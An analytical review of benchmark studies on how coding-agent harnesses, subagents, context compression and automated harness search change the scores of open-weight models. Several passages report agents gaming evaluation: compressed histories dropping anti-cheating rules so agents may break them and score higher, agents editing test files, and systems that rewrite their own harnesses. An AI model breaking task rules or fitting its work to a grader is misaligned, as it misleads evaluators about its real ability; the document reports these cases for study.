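| Change to mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.88% | 45.14% |
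| File tools added | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Task-specific subagents added | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Context compression added | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All parts added (NanoHarness) | +7.37 | +6.21 |
| Replaced by OpenCode | +8.80 | +7.34 |
| Replaced by Claude Code | +9.45 | +7.62 |

General subagents also lowered the score. Planning brought small gains, and skills helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro more than Qwen3.7-Max. NanoHarness came within about 2 points of Claude Code on both models, so a few parts reproduced most of what the much larger products add on this benchmark. The full version includes the two parts that lowered the score on their own, and might have scored higher without them.

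The gains from individual parts do not sum to the gain from the full harness. For Qwen3.7-Max, file tools and task-specific subagents, tested separately, gained a total of 10.5 points, more than the full NanoHarness did. The scores appear to come from one run per setting, and nobody has published how much average ProgramBench scores vary between reruns. However, the same parts helped or hurt both models, which would be unlikely if the differences were only noise.

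One task is jq, a command-line program that filters and reshapes JSON data. The agent learns how jq behaves by probing, which means running the original program on inputs it chooses. A probe might run the filter `.a` on `{"a": 1}` and record that jq prints `1`. The hidden tests cover thousands of such combinations of filter and input, including error messages and rare options.

In mini-SWE-agent, the agent ran 133 probes and then wrote a program that passed 1,602 of 6,491 tests (24.68%). The researchers call this excessive probing, in which an agent tests many small details, misses the core functions and rushes to finish when its budget runs low. In NanoHarness, the agent ran 43 probes, and its program passed 4,425 tests (68.17%).

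The agent made the opposite mistake on calcurse, a calendar program for the terminal. In mini-SWE-agent, it ran 3 probes before it started writing and passed 61.74% of the tests. In NanoHarness, it ran 45 and passed 75.18%. Across the benchmark, NanoHarness made very high and very low probe counts less common.

The task-specific subagents probably contributed to the jq result, since they also reduced both mistakes when used on their own. A behaviour subagent can run many probes and return only its conclusions, which keeps the raw output out of the main agent's history. With these subagents, Qwen3.7-Max made more than twice as many tool calls as in plain mini-SWE-agent, but its prompt tokens rose by only 7%. General subagents also keep raw output out of the history but lowered the score, so what a subagent is assigned to do matters too.

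The researchers picked the jq and calcurse cases as illustrations, and each compares single runs. The 43-point rise on jq adds only 0.2 points to an average over 200 tasks. The task-specific subagents also succeeded partly because the benchmark involves copying existing programs. Assigning a subagent to compare a new program with the original doesn't help when there is no original.

File tools helped both models on ProgramBench, although the 550B Nemotron model did better without them on SWE-bench. This may be because most SWE-bench repairs change a few lines, while a ProgramBench agent has to write a whole project and revise its files many times. The models differ too, and no study has run all of them on both benchmarks.

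### Why compression helped in one study and hurt in another

Context management raised scores in Fan and colleagues' tests, but compression lowered NanoHarness's scores by 4 to 5 points. The main difference is that Fan and colleagues used small context windows, which attempts without management often overflowed, so cutting the history gave the agent more time to work.

ProgramBench attempts rarely needed NanoHarness's compression, which has a budget of 350,000 tokens. In plain mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.7-Max sent an average of about 38,000 tokens per step and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 71,000. If a history grows steadily, its final length is about twice its average, which would be roughly 76,000 tokens for Qwen3.7-Max and 142,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Few attempts can have come close to the budget.

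Some of NanoHarness's compression takes effect well before that. When a tool output is very long, the harness saves it to a file and shows the model only the path and a short preview. With compression on, the average attempt fell from 104 steps to 62 for Qwen3.7-Max and from 142 to 54 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. By contrast, Fan and colleagues found that management made attempts longer in small windows.

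NanoHarness suggests that compression removed requirements and debugging details that the agent needed later. That is plausible for a task with thousands of small behaviours to reproduce. The attempts were also shorter, so the agent may have stopped too soon, perhaps because the condensed history made the work look more complete than it was. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

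ProgramBench itself does not seem to cause the loss in NanoHarness. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested three models in OpenCode with five compaction methods on ProgramBench and two other long-task benchmarks. For the two models with million-token context windows, when compaction started had no measurable effect on the score. No method beat OpenCode's default summary, and methods that discarded more text lowered the scores of some models by up to 20 points but did not affect others. The loss in NanoHarness may therefore come from its particular rules, or from how the two models tested in it respond to them.

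*CompAct-Bench* (2026) reports much larger losses. It uses only tasks that an agent had already solved with its full history. After compaction, agents solved 68.5% of them with the best compaction model and 56.7% on average. These figures overstate the damage, because agents would also fail some of these tasks on a rerun with their full history, and compaction can't show gains on tasks that were all solved before. The four strongest compaction models all failed on the same 7.3% of coding tasks, compared with 32.0% of tasks in office-style workspaces. Lost details are easier to recover in coding because the agent can usually read a file or run a test again.

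Compacting the history can also remove the rules of the task. In the OpenCode runs on ProgramBench, the first summary left out about a third of the rules against cheating, and later summaries left out more. An agent that no longer sees such a rule may break it and score higher as a result, so evaluators need to check how the agent got its answers before crediting a gain to a new compaction method.

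## Can automated search find better harnesses for a fixed model?

File tools and planning helped some models and hurt others, so the only way to find the best harness for a given model is to try several, which researchers have begun to automate. On open-weight models, harnesses found by automated search have scored much higher than a bare command line, even on tasks not used in the search, but only slightly higher than a good hand-made harness. Several of the most quoted gains come from closed models, and from harnesses that researchers tuned and scored on the same tasks.

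### The search loop

Most of the systems follow the same steps:

1. Run the fixed model in a starting harness, the seed, on a set of search tasks, and save the score and a full log of every attempt.
2. Give the logs and the harness code to a second model, the proposer, which looks for the causes of failures and rewrites the harness's prompts, tools or code.
3. Run the fixed model in the new version on the search tasks.
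4. Keep the new version if it scores higher, and otherwise return to an earlier one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds.
6. Run the best version on test tasks that played no part in the search.

Some of the best-known results skip step 6. The proposer can be the same model used in the harness or a stronger one.

In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code with the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 to propose new harnesses, and let it read the code, scores and logs of every earlier version. A typical search tries about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds and takes a few hours. In searches for a text-classification harness, the median harness scored 50.0% on the search tasks when the proposer could read the raw logs, but only about 35% when it saw just the scores and code, with or without written summaries.

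*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) differs in step 4. A coding agent edits its own harness, and the system keeps every version that can still edit code, not just the best one. It picks the next version to modify partly by score and partly by how few descendants that version has, so a mediocre version can still lead to a good one later.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, a 2025 system by Xia and colleagues, as the first software agent that changes its own harness, mainly its tools, while it works on a task. It has no separate search phase, and so no search tasks to overfit, but it has to use part of each attempt to improve itself.

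Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, ran one search procedure, called TRIAGE, on eight programming languages and three models. It is the most informative of these studies for open-weight models, because it tests a coding agent on new tasks. The table compares it with the other systems, including Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), the source of a much-repeated result on Terminal-Bench 2:

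| System | Fixed model | Benchmark | Baseline | After search | Tasks behind the final score | Size of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) | SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% | Same benchmark as the search | 80 rounds |
| AHE | GPT-5.4 (closed) | Terminal-Bench 2 | 69.7% | 77.0% | Same 89 tasks | 10 rounds, 32 hours |
| Meta-Harness | gpt-oss-120b (open) | Text classification | 40.9% | 48.6% | Separate test set | 40 harnesses |
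| Meta-Harness | gpt-oss-20b (open) | Olympiad mathematics | 47.6% | 50.6% | 200 new problems | 109 harnesses |
| TRIAGE | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (open) | Multi-SWE-bench, average of eight languages | 36.3% | 55.3% | New tasks in each language | 3 rounds per language |

The baselines differ in strength. The text classification baseline is the best hand-made harness, the mathematics baseline is the model without retrieved examples, and the other three are simple starting harnesses.

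### The rise from 69.7% to 77.0%

Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on disclosing harnesses, describe this result as obtained by "holding the model fixed" and name the model only in a later table. The figures come from *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), where the fixed model was GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort. The result is therefore not direct evidence about open-weight models. The search started from a harness with a single shell tool, and GPT-5.4 also analysed the logs and proposed the edits.

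The final score covers the same 89 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks that the search used, so luck in choosing the winner inflates the score. Suppose ten versions of a harness are equally good, and a rerun changes 14% of outcomes, as on SWE-bench Verified. With two attempts at each of the 89 tasks, a version's score would have a standard deviation of about 2 points, and the best of the ten would on average score about 3 points above its true level, which is a sizeable part of the 7.3-point gain.

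The winning harness may also contain lessons that fit only particular tasks. Lin and colleagues tested its parts separately, and the most useful was a memory file with 12 lessons, which alone raised the score to 75.3%. One lesson, about cancelling jobs queued beyond a limit, seems more like the answer to one task than general advice. When the team moved the whole harness to SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5.4, it scored 75.6%, compared with 75.2% for the seed. The difference is two tasks out of 500, although the agent used 12% fewer tokens.

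The harness did better when the team kept the benchmark and changed the model. The open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 51.7% with the seed harness and 61.8% with the harness tuned on GPT-5.4, a gain of nine tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus, whose open-weight status is unclear, gained 6.3 points. The harness clearly helps models other than GPT-5.4, but both models attempted the same 89 tasks used for tuning, so any task-specific lessons would have helped them too.

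### Overfitting to the search tasks

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested AHE's search loop on tasks held out from the search. They split Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark, into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. They also switched off the part of AHE that looks up public harnesses, so that every improvement had to come from the search itself.

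Three closed models averaged 63.2% on the 34 test tasks both with the seed harness and after the search. One model gained 1.2 points, one lost 1.4 and one did not change. Assuming the same 14% flip rate, this average is uncertain by about 5 points either way, so the search may have produced a small gain, but probably not one of 7 points. The test used five rounds with one attempt per task, about half the rounds and attempts of the original, so it may have missed some improvements.

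Wang and colleagues also compared the search with a simpler use of the same computation, in which the model makes five attempts in the seed harness and chooses one without access to the tests. This raised the average from 68.2% to 72.3%, while the harness from the search scored 67.4%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the search because the search is a one-time cost, while five attempts cost five times as much as one on every future task.

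The search may have had little to find on Terminal-Bench, because a model with a shell already solves most of the tasks it could solve with any harness. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent has to discover, leaves more room for improvement. Changing the harness separately for each game raised the score of Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model, from 43.3 to 77.5 out of 100. This gain reflects adaptation to a game in progress rather than a generally better harness.

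Meta-Harness's Terminal-Bench result also comes from closed models and from the same tasks used in the search. With Claude Opus 4.6, it beat the best hand-made harness it started from by 1.7 points. Lee and colleagues argue that 89 tasks are too few to split into search and test sets, and they checked the winning harness for text copied from the tasks. That check can catch memorised answers, but not a harness that scored best by luck.

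Claw-SWE-Bench has a similar case with open models. The search that turned GenericAgent into the benchmark's Meta-Harness entry added only 2.8 points with GLM 5.1 and 3.4 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, even though the search used the test tasks.

### Open models on new tasks

The Meta-Harness results on gpt-oss use separate test tasks, but these are simpler than coding-agent tasks. In text classification, the harness decides which labelled examples to store and show to the model. The 7.7-point gain over the best earlier method is uneven across tasks. The score for predicting criminal charges rose from 29% to 45%, while the score for predicting the ingredients of a chemical reaction fell from 16% to 14%. On nine further datasets, the lead was 2.9 points.

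In mathematics, the harness looks up solved problems that resemble the new one. It added 3.0 points for gpt-oss-20b, but a standard text-search method added 1.3, so the automated search for a better harness accounts for only 1.7 of the 3.0 points, or about ten more correct answers in 600 attempts.

*One Recipe, Many Harnesses* comes closest to showing what search can do for a released coding model. Its tasks come from Multi-SWE-bench, a collection of real repairs like those in SWE-bench but in several programming languages. For each language and model, the search used 20 tasks, and the researchers set aside 50 others for the final test. Each attempt could take up to 80 steps and cost up to $1.50. The same model did the tasks and proposed edits to the harness, so DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved its own harness.

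The seed is a two-sentence prompt, a few instructions for submitting a patch, and a shell. After each round, TRIAGE uses the grader's records to sort the failures, such as attempts that ran out of budget, left the project unable to compile, or contained a wrong fix. The proposer then edits the prompt, the tools, a memory file, or hooks (code that runs at fixed points in the loop). It must also list the tasks it expects each round's edits to fix or break, and this list is checked against the next round's results.

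Four rules limit overfitting and bad edits. The memory file can hold at most 12 short lessons, and the software rejects any lesson that names a specific task. A new version loses points for failing tasks that the best earlier version solved. If no version beats the seed on the search tasks, the search returns the seed.

These are the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the test tasks:

| Language | Seed | mini-SWE-agent | After search | Search minus mini-SWE-agent (points) |
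|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 24.3% | 35.7% | 54.3% | +18.6 |
| JavaScript | 38.9% | 46.3% | 59.3% | +13.0 |
| C++ | 34.3% | 60.0% | 65.7% | +5.7 |
| Go | 18.5% | 27.8% | 33.3% | +5.5 |
| C | 38.3% | 65.0% | 65.0% | 0.0 |
| TypeScript | 44.2% | 65.4% | 63.5% | −1.9 |
| Python | 73.2% | 71.4% | 66.1% | −5.3 |
| Rust | 18.5% | 44.4% | 35.2% | −9.2 |
| Average | 36.3% | 52.0% | 55.3% | +3.3 |

The search improved on the seed harness by 19 points on average, but mini-SWE-agent already beat the seed by nearly 16. The remaining 3.3-point gain is uncertain. The plan was three attempts at each of the 50 test tasks, or 150 per language, but Yang and colleagues count only 2,820 test attempts across all 24 combinations of language and model. That leaves at most about 59 per combination for each of the seed and evolved harnesses. The gains over the seed have standard deviations of 4 to 10 points per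 language. If the comparison with mini-SWE-agent is about as noisy, only the gain over it in Java is clearly larger than chance would produce.

Of the two closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 24 to 80 points over the seed in every language except Python, while GPT-5-mini's changes were all too small to distinguish from chance.

### What the search learned

Most of the gains came from stopping a few habits that lost the agent points. In C++ with Claude Haiku 4.5, 16 of the seed's 18 failures on the search tasks happened because the agent fixed the code but then added its own tests to the project's test files. The grader tries to insert the official tests into those same files, and if the two sets of changes conflict, no test runs and a correct fix scores zero. The proposer wrote a rule against editing test files, and later added a hook that reminds the model to build the project and run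 the failing test before it submits.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash also tended to change test files. It solved 81 test tasks more often after the search than before. On 81% of those tasks, its patch in the seed harness had changed a test file, and on another 10% the project's tests could no longer run. These gains depend heavily on how the benchmark grades. A programmer would probably accept the same fix with an extra test, and might even prefer it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the gain partly reflects the harness adapting to the grader.

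This also explains why Python gained nothing. The models rarely made these mistakes in Python even with the seed, so the search had little to correct. The researchers found no case in which the new harness enabled a repair the model could not otherwise have written.

Another experiment tested whether the search could learn a new fact. In a modified environment, the obvious test command failed with an error message that named the remedy. The search did not learn to use the remedy and produced its usual advice about checking one's work. The score on new tasks fell from 76.1% to 71.7%, which is within the noise.

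### Moving a harness to another language

To see how much of a harness is general, Yang and colleagues moved the ones tuned for DeepSeek-V4-Flash between languages. They measured the share of the gain that survived:

ρ = (u − m) / (n − m)

Here m is the seed's score in the new language, n is the score of the native harness, which was tuned for that language, and u is the score of the borrowed harness. A value of 1 means the borrowed harness does as well as the native one, and a negative value means it does worse than the seed.

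Harnesses borrowed from another language beat the seed harness in 18 of 20 pairings and kept 63% of the native gain on average. Their general advice, such as leaving test files alone, making small changes and running the failing test before submitting, carries over well because it is nearly the same for every language, but their build and test commands do not. A list of ten general rules without these commands matched the native harness in Go and JavaScript but kept only about half to two-thirds of the gain in TypeScript, C++ and Java.

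One transfer, from JavaScript to TypeScript, failed badly. The JavaScript harness had a ρ of −2.30 in TypeScript, which works out to a score of about zero, against 44.2% for the seed. The researchers attribute this to a missing type-checking rule, which JavaScript doesn't need. But the seed lacks that rule too, so something else in the borrowed harness probably caused the failure. Anyone who reuses a harness should test it first, even if the new language is closely related.

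### Stronger proposers and more rounds

A stronger proposer made little difference in the one direct test on an open model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 18.5% on Go tasks with the seed harness. Its score rose to 34.2% with the small open model gpt-oss-20b as the proposer, 33.3% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash itself and 35.6% with the closed Claude Sonnet 4.6. Someone without access to closed models could therefore have achieved about the same gain. But a rule against editing test files is easy to find when the grader's records point to it, and other improvements may need a better proposer. Lee and colleagues think their kind of search became practical only with the coding agents of early 2026. If so, a released model can gain from progress in other models without changes to its own weights.

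Including the tests on new tasks, searching with TRIAGE had a modest cost of about $59 in agent runs for each combination of language and model, or $1,415 for all 24 searches. Across all of the study's experiments, running the agent cost $3,667, while analysing failures and proposing edits cost $256.

There is less evidence on repeated rounds, but it suggests that the first ones bring most of the gain. In the C++ search with Claude Haiku 4.5, the score on the search tasks rose from 10.0% to 62.5% in the first round and to 72.5% in the second, and the third added nothing. Later edits can also duplicate earlier ones. When Lin and colleagues tested three parts of AHE's harness separately, the gains totaled 11.1 points, but the complete harness gained only 7.3, partly because several parts made the agent repeat the same final checks. The proposer was also poor at predicting which tasks an edit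 would break. Only 12% of the tasks it expected to break did.

A better harness can exist even when a search has stalled. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a system that gained nothing on GAIA, whose questions vary a lot, until it kept separate variants of the harness, after which it gained 13.6%. *MESH-Harness* (2026), which recombines modules from different versions, gained another 5.6 to 7.8 points after its first round. *HarnessFlow* (2026), which searches a tree of versions, scored an average of 4.0 points higher than Meta-Harness on the test tasks of six benchmarks. The summaries of these results do not name the fixed models, so they are evidence about search methods but not yet about open-weight models.

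## Do harness gains shrink as models get stronger?

Automated searches for better harnesses found little to improve where a strong model with a shell could already do most of the work. If the same is true of hand-made harnesses, weaker models get most of the gains, and a strong open-weight model has little to gain from later harnesses. Studies of bug repair mostly support this, since several of the strongest open models score almost the same in a minimal harness as in a product harness. But the strongest models gain the most on some longer, more open-ended tasks, so part of the gain has moved to those tasks instead of levelling off.

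### Ten models in two harnesses

*Beyond the Model*, the September 2026 paper that also describes NanoHarness, has the broadest test. It ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and ranked the models in each family by a public index of coding ability. The tasks were random samples of 300 from SWE-bench Pro and 70 from ProgramBench, plus all 54 from GitTaskBench, where an agent has to complete a practical job with the help of an existing code project.

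The paper calls both families open-weight, which is wrong for part of the Qwen line. Alibaba has kept the weights of Qwen3.7-Max and its other top models private since late 2025, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, a DeepLearning.AI article. This probably applies to all three Max models in the test, and the status of the two Plus models is unclear. DeepSeek has published the weights of all five of its models in the test, so the DeepSeek half of the study is the direct evidence on open-weight models.

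On SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent narrowed across the Qwen models, from 6.00 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 with Qwen3.7-Max. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode added little for DeepSeek-R1, the lowest-ranked, and more for the models between it and the newest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest, scored 34.3% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent, a difference of two tasks.

These changes are small for samples of this size. Along the Qwen line, the lead fell from 18 of 300 tasks to 8, or 3.3 points. At a flip rate of 14%, the standard deviation is 2.2 points for a single lead and 3.1 points for the difference between two, so chance would often produce a fall this large. The lead narrowed gradually over the five models, which makes a real trend more likely, but the researchers ran each pairing only once. They set the temperature to 0, which reduces the variation between runs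 but does not remove it.

They also ran the models with thinking off, which may have favoured OpenCode. In Liu and Han's test, switching thinking off hurt a Qwen model in mini-SWE-agent but not in OpenCode, so the gap between the two harnesses might be smaller with thinking on. DeepSeek-R1 seems to have kept reasoning anyway. In mini-SWE-agent, it generated about 31,000 tokens per task in 18 steps, while DeepSeek-V3 generated 1,900 in 16.

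### Too weak to benefit, or too strong to need it

The researchers explain the DeepSeek results by saying that a complex harness helps models of intermediate strength most. Weaker models can't use one reliably, and stronger models solve many tasks without it.

The average number of steps per task on SWE-bench Pro fits this account:

| Model | Steps in mini-SWE-agent | Steps in OpenCode | Tool calls in OpenCode |
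|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.7 | 9.0 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.9 | 36.4 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 58.7 | 74.9 | 74.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.0 | 89.4 | 101.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.8 | 32.0 | 70.4 |

DeepSeek-R1 stopped after nine steps in OpenCode, which is too few for most repairs. DeepSeek-V3 worked more than twice as long in OpenCode as in mini-SWE-agent. The planning tool similarly kept the smallest Nemotron model working in Fan and colleagues' tests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made about two tool calls per step in OpenCode and finished in half as many steps, but its score barely changed. Successive Qwen models also made more tool calls per step in OpenCode, rising from 1.1 to 1.9, but still took 36 to 38 steps.

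A threshold in model strength is easier to see in a harness that depends on the model's own judgment. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), a second copy of the model reviews each step before the harness carries it out, and can replace it. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this harness scored 4.0 points higher on the USPTO benchmark than one found by automated search, but it scored 1.0 point lower with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 12.0 points lower with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The Qwen reviewer replaced 66% of the steps it checked, and its changes did more harm than good.

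The threshold may apply only to harnesses designed for capable models. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, tested five harnesses on four open-weight models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion weights. The 18 tasks required the agent to produce files, which a program scored from 0 to 1. With the smallest model, Mingbird, a harness that Wang and Huang wrote for small models, averaged 0.66, and the best of the other four averaged 0.19. With the largest model, Mingbird averaged 0.97 and the best of the others averaged 0.89.

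The smallest model needed a harness that could stop it from repeating failed commands. In one task in the minimal harness Pi, it sent a folder-listing command 274 times, almost always in the same form. The command failed each time, and the error messages filled the context window before the model had written anything. Mingbird blocked the repeated call and cut the history from 7,033 tokens to 2,237, and the model then finished the task. A model that can't make use of OpenCode may therefore still gain a lot from a harness built around its weaknesses. However, Wang and Huang built the winning harness themselves and tested it on only 18 tasks.

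The trend in their results also depends on the measure. Mingbird's lead over its best rival fell from 0.46 with the smallest model to 0.07 with the largest, but the gap between the best and worst harness rose from 0.65 to 0.78. Wang and Huang conclude that they can't tell from their data whether harness effects grow or shrink with model size. A harness that fails with every model can make the effect seem to grow, and tasks that the largest model always solves can make it seem to shrink. A model from another family in the middle of the range can produce a false peak. The DeepSeek peak may be false for a similar reason, because DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model and differs from DeepSeek-V3 in more than strength.

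### Larger gains on open-ended work

On ProgramBench, OpenCode did not help the weaker models more than the stronger ones. Only the newest models, such as Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, benefited consistently. OpenCode raised these two models' scores by 8.8 and 7.3 points on the full benchmark, compared with 2.7 and 0.6 points on SWE-bench Pro.

On GitTaskBench, models similarly started to benefit from OpenCode at Qwen3.6-Max in one family and at DeepSeek-V3.1 in the other. These turning points are rough, because one task is worth 1.9 points and a comparison of two single runs would reliably detect only gaps of about 14 points or more.

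*Beyond the Model* offers two reasons for the contrast. First, a repair follows a fairly fixed routine and usually changes a few functions, while rebuilding a program can take tens of thousands of lines and many decisions about how to organise the work. Second, developers may have trained their models on tasks like those in SWE-bench, so the models no longer need a harness to supply the routine. If the second explanation is right, harness gains would fade on any work developers train for, even hard work. The study doesn't test either explanation separately.

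### Three strong models on 642 repairs

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* compares harnesses on bug repair more precisely. It ran three open-weight models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling, on all 642 tasks at their highest thinking settings. The harness mini-SWE-agent stopped any command after 30 seconds, while Pi and OpenCode had no such limit and added file tools. Every attempt had a million-token context window, a 50-minute limit and no internet access except to reach the model.

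The benchmark also has a Hard set of 51 tasks. To qualify, a task had to defeat at least two of five model families, and an expert review then removed a few candidates. The table gives the share of all 642 tasks solved, followed by the number of Hard tasks solved:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Gap on all tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6%, 43 | 96.6%, 44 | 96.4%, 44 | 0.9 |
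| Kimi K3 | 97.5%, 45 | 96.0%, 41 | 97.7%, 45 | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9%, 29 | 84.1%, 21 | 91.6%, 32 | 7.5 |

None of GLM-5.3's differences between harnesses is statistically significant. For Kimi K3, only the gap between Pi and OpenCode is significant (p = 0.03), and one such result among nine comparisons could easily be chance. Inkling's shortfall in Pi is much too large to be chance. Inkling solved 66 tasks in OpenCode that it failed in Pi, and 18 in Pi that it failed in OpenCode.

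The harness had a larger effect on Kimi K3's token use, which was 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in all three harnesses.

The scores come from one counted attempt per task. If an attempt ran out of time or crashed without a passing result, the researchers repeated it and counted the second attempt. This gave some tasks another chance, but the same rule applied to all nine pairings.

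### Why 0.3% of the variance can be a three-point gap

The same study attributes 31.7% of the variance in results to the task, 2.65% to the model, 0.29% to the harness, and 0.36% to the particular pairing of model and harness. The remaining 65.0% is unexplained. Most of it is probably chance, but it also includes any tendency of a harness to do well on particular tasks, and the two can't be separated with only one attempt per task.

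The harness share seems to suggest that the choice of harness hardly matters, but it describes how well the harness predicts one attempt at one task. An attempt counts as 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the pass rate is p, the variance of these results is

p(1 − p)

The nine scores average 93.9%, so the total variance is 0.939 × 0.061, or about 0.057.

The published share of 0.29% corresponds to a gap of 3 points between the best and worst harness. Averaged over the three models, mini-SWE-agent scored 94.3%, Pi 92.2% and OpenCode 95.2%. These averages differ from the overall mean by 0.4, −1.7 and 1.3 points, so the mean squared difference is about 1.6 squared points, or 0.00016 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing this by 0.057 gives 0.28%, which matches the published share apart from rounding.

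The harness explains a small share of the variance because that share depends on the square of the gap between scores. If two harnesses scored 50% and 60%, the choice of harness would explain only 1% of the variance, although a 10-point difference would matter to anyone choosing between them. SE-Agent's 23.2-point gain over SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V3-0324 would explain 5.5%. To explain half the variance, a better harness would have to raise the score from about 15% to 85%.

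Because luck mostly cancels out over 642 tasks, each score in the study has a standard error of only 0.6 to 1.4 points.

Variance also exaggerates the difference between models and harnesses because it squares the gaps. The model explains nine times as much variance as the harness, but the gap between models is only about three times as wide. Averaged over harnesses, the three models range from 88.5% to 97.1%, or 8.5 points, compared with 3 points for the harnesses. Both shares of variance also depend on which models are tested. A study with only GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 would have found even smaller effects.

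### How much of the shrinkage is a ceiling effect?

A model that solves 96% of the tasks can't gain more than 4 points from any harness. Six of the nine scores in SWE-Bench Pro V2 are above 95%, so the small gaps for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 don't show that these models are insensitive to the harness.

Counting failures makes the comparison fairer. Kimi K3 failed 26 tasks in Pi and 15 in OpenCode, or 42% fewer. Inkling failed 102 in Pi and 54 in OpenCode, or 47% fewer. Switching from Pi to OpenCode reduced failures by a similar proportion for both models, even though Kimi K3's score rose by 1.7 points and Inkling's by 7.5. The Kimi K3 figure is uncertain because it rests on a difference of 11 tasks. GLM-5.3 did not improve, with 22 failures in Pi and 23 in OpenCode.

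Suppose a harness multiplies every model's odds of success by 1.5, where the odds are the chance of solving a task divided by the chance of failing it. The gain in points then depends on the score the model starts from:

| Score before | Score after | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.3% | 4.3 |
| 34% | 43.6% | 9.6 |
| 50% | 60.0% | 10.0 |
| 90% | 93.1% | 3.1 |
| 97% | 98.0% | 1.0 |

The gain is largest for models in the middle, even though the harness improves every model's odds by the same factor. The gain could therefore rise and fall, as it does in the DeepSeek line, without any threshold in a model's ability to use a harness.

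But a ceiling can't explain the whole DeepSeek result. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored about 34% on SWE-bench Pro. At that score, this calculation predicts a gain of nearly 10 points, but the model gained 0.6. The later version of the benchmark repaired or dropped many flawed tasks. No harness could have solved some of them, but they probably don't account for most of the model's failures. OpenCode seems to have added little to what this model could already do with a shell on bug repair.

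Older results for closed models show both effects. *Beyond the Model* compares SWE-bench Verified leaderboard entries that use the same Claude model in different harnesses. OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. It removed 29% of mini-SWE-agent's failures with the older model and 16% with the newer one, so its benefit did shrink. The lead of another harness, "Tools", fell from 10.4 points to 7.5, but the share of failures it removed barely changed, from 22% to 21%. Its lead shrank almost entirely because there were fewer failures left to fix. These are separate leaderboard submissions, so settings other than the harness may have differed.

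Guo and colleagues report a wider contrast on the same benchmark. Published GPT-4o scores ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% across harnesses, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scores ranged from 73.2% to 77.6%. The Claude range combines two models, so it doesn't isolate the harness's effect.

### Hard tasks with small differences between harnesses

If a ceiling were the only reason for small gaps, they should widen again on harder tasks. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is a useful test of this because no agent came near the maximum score. Its benchmark, MicroPerf-Bench, has 65 tasks built on microservice applications, in which many small programs work together over a network. The researchers slowed each application down, for example by adding unnecessary calls between services, and the agent has to make it fast again without breaking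 it.

The score is the share of the lost speed that the agent recovers:

S = 100 · (L_D − L_O) / (L_D − L_R)

L_D is the average response time of the slowed application, L_O the time after the agent's changes, and L_R the time of the original. Scores below 0 count as 0 and scores above 100 as 100. If the original took 9 milliseconds, the slowed version 14 and the agent's version 11.5, the agent would score 50. A change that breaks a function or removes a safeguard such as a security check scores 0.

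The team ran three models in three harnesses, with three attempts at every task, for 1,755 runs in total. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have open weights, but Qwen3.7-Max does not.

| Harness | GLM-5.2 | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 40.2 | 31.8 | 29.4 |
| OpenHands | 42.0 | 39.2 | 29.8 |
| Claude Code | 38.3 | 39.4 | 23.4 |
| Best minus worst | 3.7 | 7.6 | 6.4 |

Model choice mattered more than harness choice. Averaged over the harnesses, GLM-5.2 beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 12.7 points (p = 0.001). Averaged over the models, OpenHands beat Claude Code by 3.3 points and OpenCode by 3.2, but neither gap was statistically significant. The p-value for the Claude Code gap (0.13) implies a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 6 points or more between harnesses. Gaps between harnesses were larger for individual models,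 and the best harness wasn't the same for all three. In *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark that Liu and Han cite, scores ranged over 4.9 points across five harnesses and 16.8 points across twelve models, which is a similar ratio.

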